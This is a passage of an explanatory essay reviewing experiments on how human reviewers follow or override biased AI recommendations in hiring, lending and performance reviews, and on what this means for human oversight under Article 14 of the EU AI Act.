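Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here racial groups and high or low status. A faster response to one pairing suggests that the person associates those two categories more strongly. Many employers use such tests in bias training.

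The University of Washington reports that bias dropped 13% when people took the test first, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Although taking the test first changed how far people matched race to job status (p = 0.006), none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. The 13% describes a trend towards choosing Black candidates for well-paid jobs, with a similar trend for Hispanic candidates. It is also an average across all conditions, including the one without AI, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped without making them more resistant to the AI.

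Doubting the AI gave people limited protection from its bias. Even among those who called its recommendations poor, selections of mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is because people recognise familiar stereotypes more easily. The analysis was exploratory, so the results need to be tested in another experiment.

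The participants were online workers who received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, regardless of whom they chose. Many had a little hiring experience, which did not predict their choices, but few would have had to defend a shortlist to a client. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, which the researchers excluded. A recruiter with a reputation to protect might read more carefully. But the researchers set the four-minute limit to match the pace of real CV screening, so recruiters work under similar time pressure. The experiment shows that a human reviewer can fail to correct an AI's bias, but the 90% figure does not estimate how often this happens in a recruitment office.

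### Professionals with fair and discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test, such as adding up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

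About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI.

In a conference summary of the study, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the professionals' choices matched the AI's recommendations 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. Tossing a coin between two applicants would match a clear recommendation half the time, so the professionals were far from copying the AI, but the warning did not make them more selective about which AI to follow. Money may be part of the reason, because those who believed that men would solve more sums had something to gain from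 an AI that favoured men.

The participants' own preferences also introduced bias. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and professionals overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

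Evidence from daily work is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could choose whether to look at an AI's list of suggested candidates before searching the CV database. The AI's lists alone were the least balanced between men and women. Recruiters searching on their own did better, and recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more people did best.

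Recruiters chose whether to use the suggestions for each job, often based on its industry and how hard it seemed to fill, so the jobs handled with and without suggestions may have differed from the start. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and sex, so its recruiters could hardly favour men deliberately, whereas every CV in the American experiment indicated the candidate's race. The Danish results may therefore be due as much to the hidden information as to the recruiters' judgement.

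### Better AI and less effort

Even a reviewer who could correct an AI needs a reason to make the effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI weakens that reason. For example, suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and a wrong one 0. Checking an application thoroughly always reveals the right decision but takes effort that the recruiter values at 0.2, so it is worth 0.8. Accepting the AI's recommendation without checking the application is worth the probability that the recommendation is right, so checking is the better choice only when that probability is below 0.8.

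If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is better (0.8 against 0.75), and every decision is right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting is better (0.85 against 0.8), and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI, but the employer gets more mistakes. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI is surer about some candidates than others, and the recruiter checks only those it is less sure about. The accuracy of the decisions falls as the AI improves, then rises again as the AI approaches perfection.

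The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always works. If recruiters are often wrong even after careful reading, accepting a good AI's answer can be best for the employer too. The model fits best when the person knows something the AI doesn't.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who were paid their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters learned how accurate their AI was and practised with it first. The table covers the 32 applications that counted, with figures adjusted for recruiters' backgrounds.

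| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The difference in time between the 75% and 85% systems is clear, though recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each application. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Neither system made recruiters worse than having no AI, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), says that the 85% system did.

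Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% instead of 74% if they had accepted every recommendation. They rejected about 26 of every 100, and to end up 11 points below the AI, they must have rejected about 18 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. These counts are rough, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. But recruiters also rejected 15% of the recommendations from an AI that they knew to be almost always right. Despite the study's title, they lost more right answers through under-reliance than through inattention.

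Collins doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the effect on time. He adds that the instructions gave the better AI a higher number and also described it in warmer words. Perhaps the words made people relax, in which case an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more soberly.

The experiment measured accuracy, not discrimination, but the argument about incentives applies more strongly to bias. A recruiter who fails to spot a weak applicant may hear about it from the client, but one who passes over one of several equally good applicants loses nothing, because the person hired does the job just as well. The harm is to the rejected applicant, who seldom learns the reason.

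### Managers who ignored low ratings

Managers who review staff have the opposite incentive, because they have to face the person they rate. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a study for *The Accounting Review* in which Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested how this affects managers' use of an algorithm. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate an imaginary employee. An algorithm had rated the employee's work with customers, and managers could use its rating or ignore it.

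About 60% used the rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. If a company's managers behave this way, they will use the algorithm's authority to support good ratings and leave out many bad ones, so the results will look objective but still reflect the managers' leniency.

Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. Letting them change the calculation, by giving some kinds of customer feedback more weight than others, raised use of the low rating to 63%. According to *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, an earlier version of the study, managers felt they understood the rating better when they could do this. But greater use doesn't necessarily mean greater fairness, because a manager who can change the weights can also look for ones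 that produce a more lenient score.

The employee was imaginary, so no manager had to deliver bad news, and a real relationship might well make the gap larger. The experiment also doesn't establish that the low rating was right. It does show that managers judged the same algorithm by whether they liked its answer. A company that only counts how often its managers override an algorithm would not see this.

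### What a human reviewer can correct

A reviewer can correct a mistake that is visible in one person's file, such as a nursing licence the system overlooked or a career break it counted as a dismissal. Reviewers can also add facts the system never had. But they have to read the file to do this, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had little time for that. They spent an average of 19 to 30 seconds on each application, depending on which AI they had.

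When a system favors white candidates over equally good ones, no single file contains the mistake. Suppose a fair system puts mostly white candidates on half of its shortlists, and a biased one does so on three quarters. A recruiter who sees four shortlists from the biased system will typically find three that are mostly white. A fair system would produce at least three out of four about 31% of the time, so the recruiter has no good reason to suspect bias. Over 40 shortlists, the biased system would typically produce 30 that are mostly white, while a fair one would produce at least that many in only about one in 900 sets of 40. Recruiters who approve shortlists one at a time would need these totals to see the bias.

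Someone therefore has to test the system for bias. An employer can do this by comparing selection rates between groups or by submitting the same CV under different names. Hiding names from recruiters can limit the bias they add themselves, as it may have done at Jobindex, but it doesn't help candidates the system never recommended.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of them. The article explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, and companies that supply high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this bias as a legal problem.

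These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

There is good evidence that knowing an AI can be wrong does little to stop people from following it. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment received an explicit warning that their AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed its recommendations as often as others followed those of a fair AI. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still accepted planted errors. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own account of Gaudeul's study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and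 Caliskan (2025) likewise argue that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, and they call for more public and private funding to assess how AI systems affect people.

Defenders can answer that Article 14 requires more than awareness. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that employers must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On this reading, a recruiter with four minutes per vacancy and no power to reopen a shortlist does not meet the law's requirements for an overseer, and experiments on hurried reviewers provide little evidence about whether proper oversight would work. *Better together* supports a broad reading of the overseer's task, which may include responding to unfair results as well as technical faults.

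The defence is right about the text, but the power to override can be misused. Lin's managers used it to avoid unwelcome ratings, Gaudeul's professionals used it to bring back their preference for their own nationality, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters mostly used it to reject good advice. The power to override helps when overseers know when to use it, and participants in Gaudeul's study asked for guidance on this. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticises both laws for paying too little attention to the quality of oversight.

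Overseers also need measurements that can reveal discrimination. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, uses the example of a system that scores video interviews. It names unfair discrimination as the risk, but the outcomes it lists are time to hire and the later performance of those hired. Neither would reveal a suitable applicant who got a low score and went elsewhere. Selection rates for each group would at least show where the system might be discriminating.

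Enforcement will be difficult because a court can't establish that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* uses hiring to show how unclear this can be. The system's supplier and the employer may define fairness differently, and it is uncertain whether the overseer has to follow the supplier's definition. The article concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof. A rejected applicant would find it hard to show that a recruiter deferred too much to the system in a single decision. A year of the employer's selection rates would be better evidence that the system and its reviewers together had treated a group unfairly, even if nobody could say which of them was to blame.
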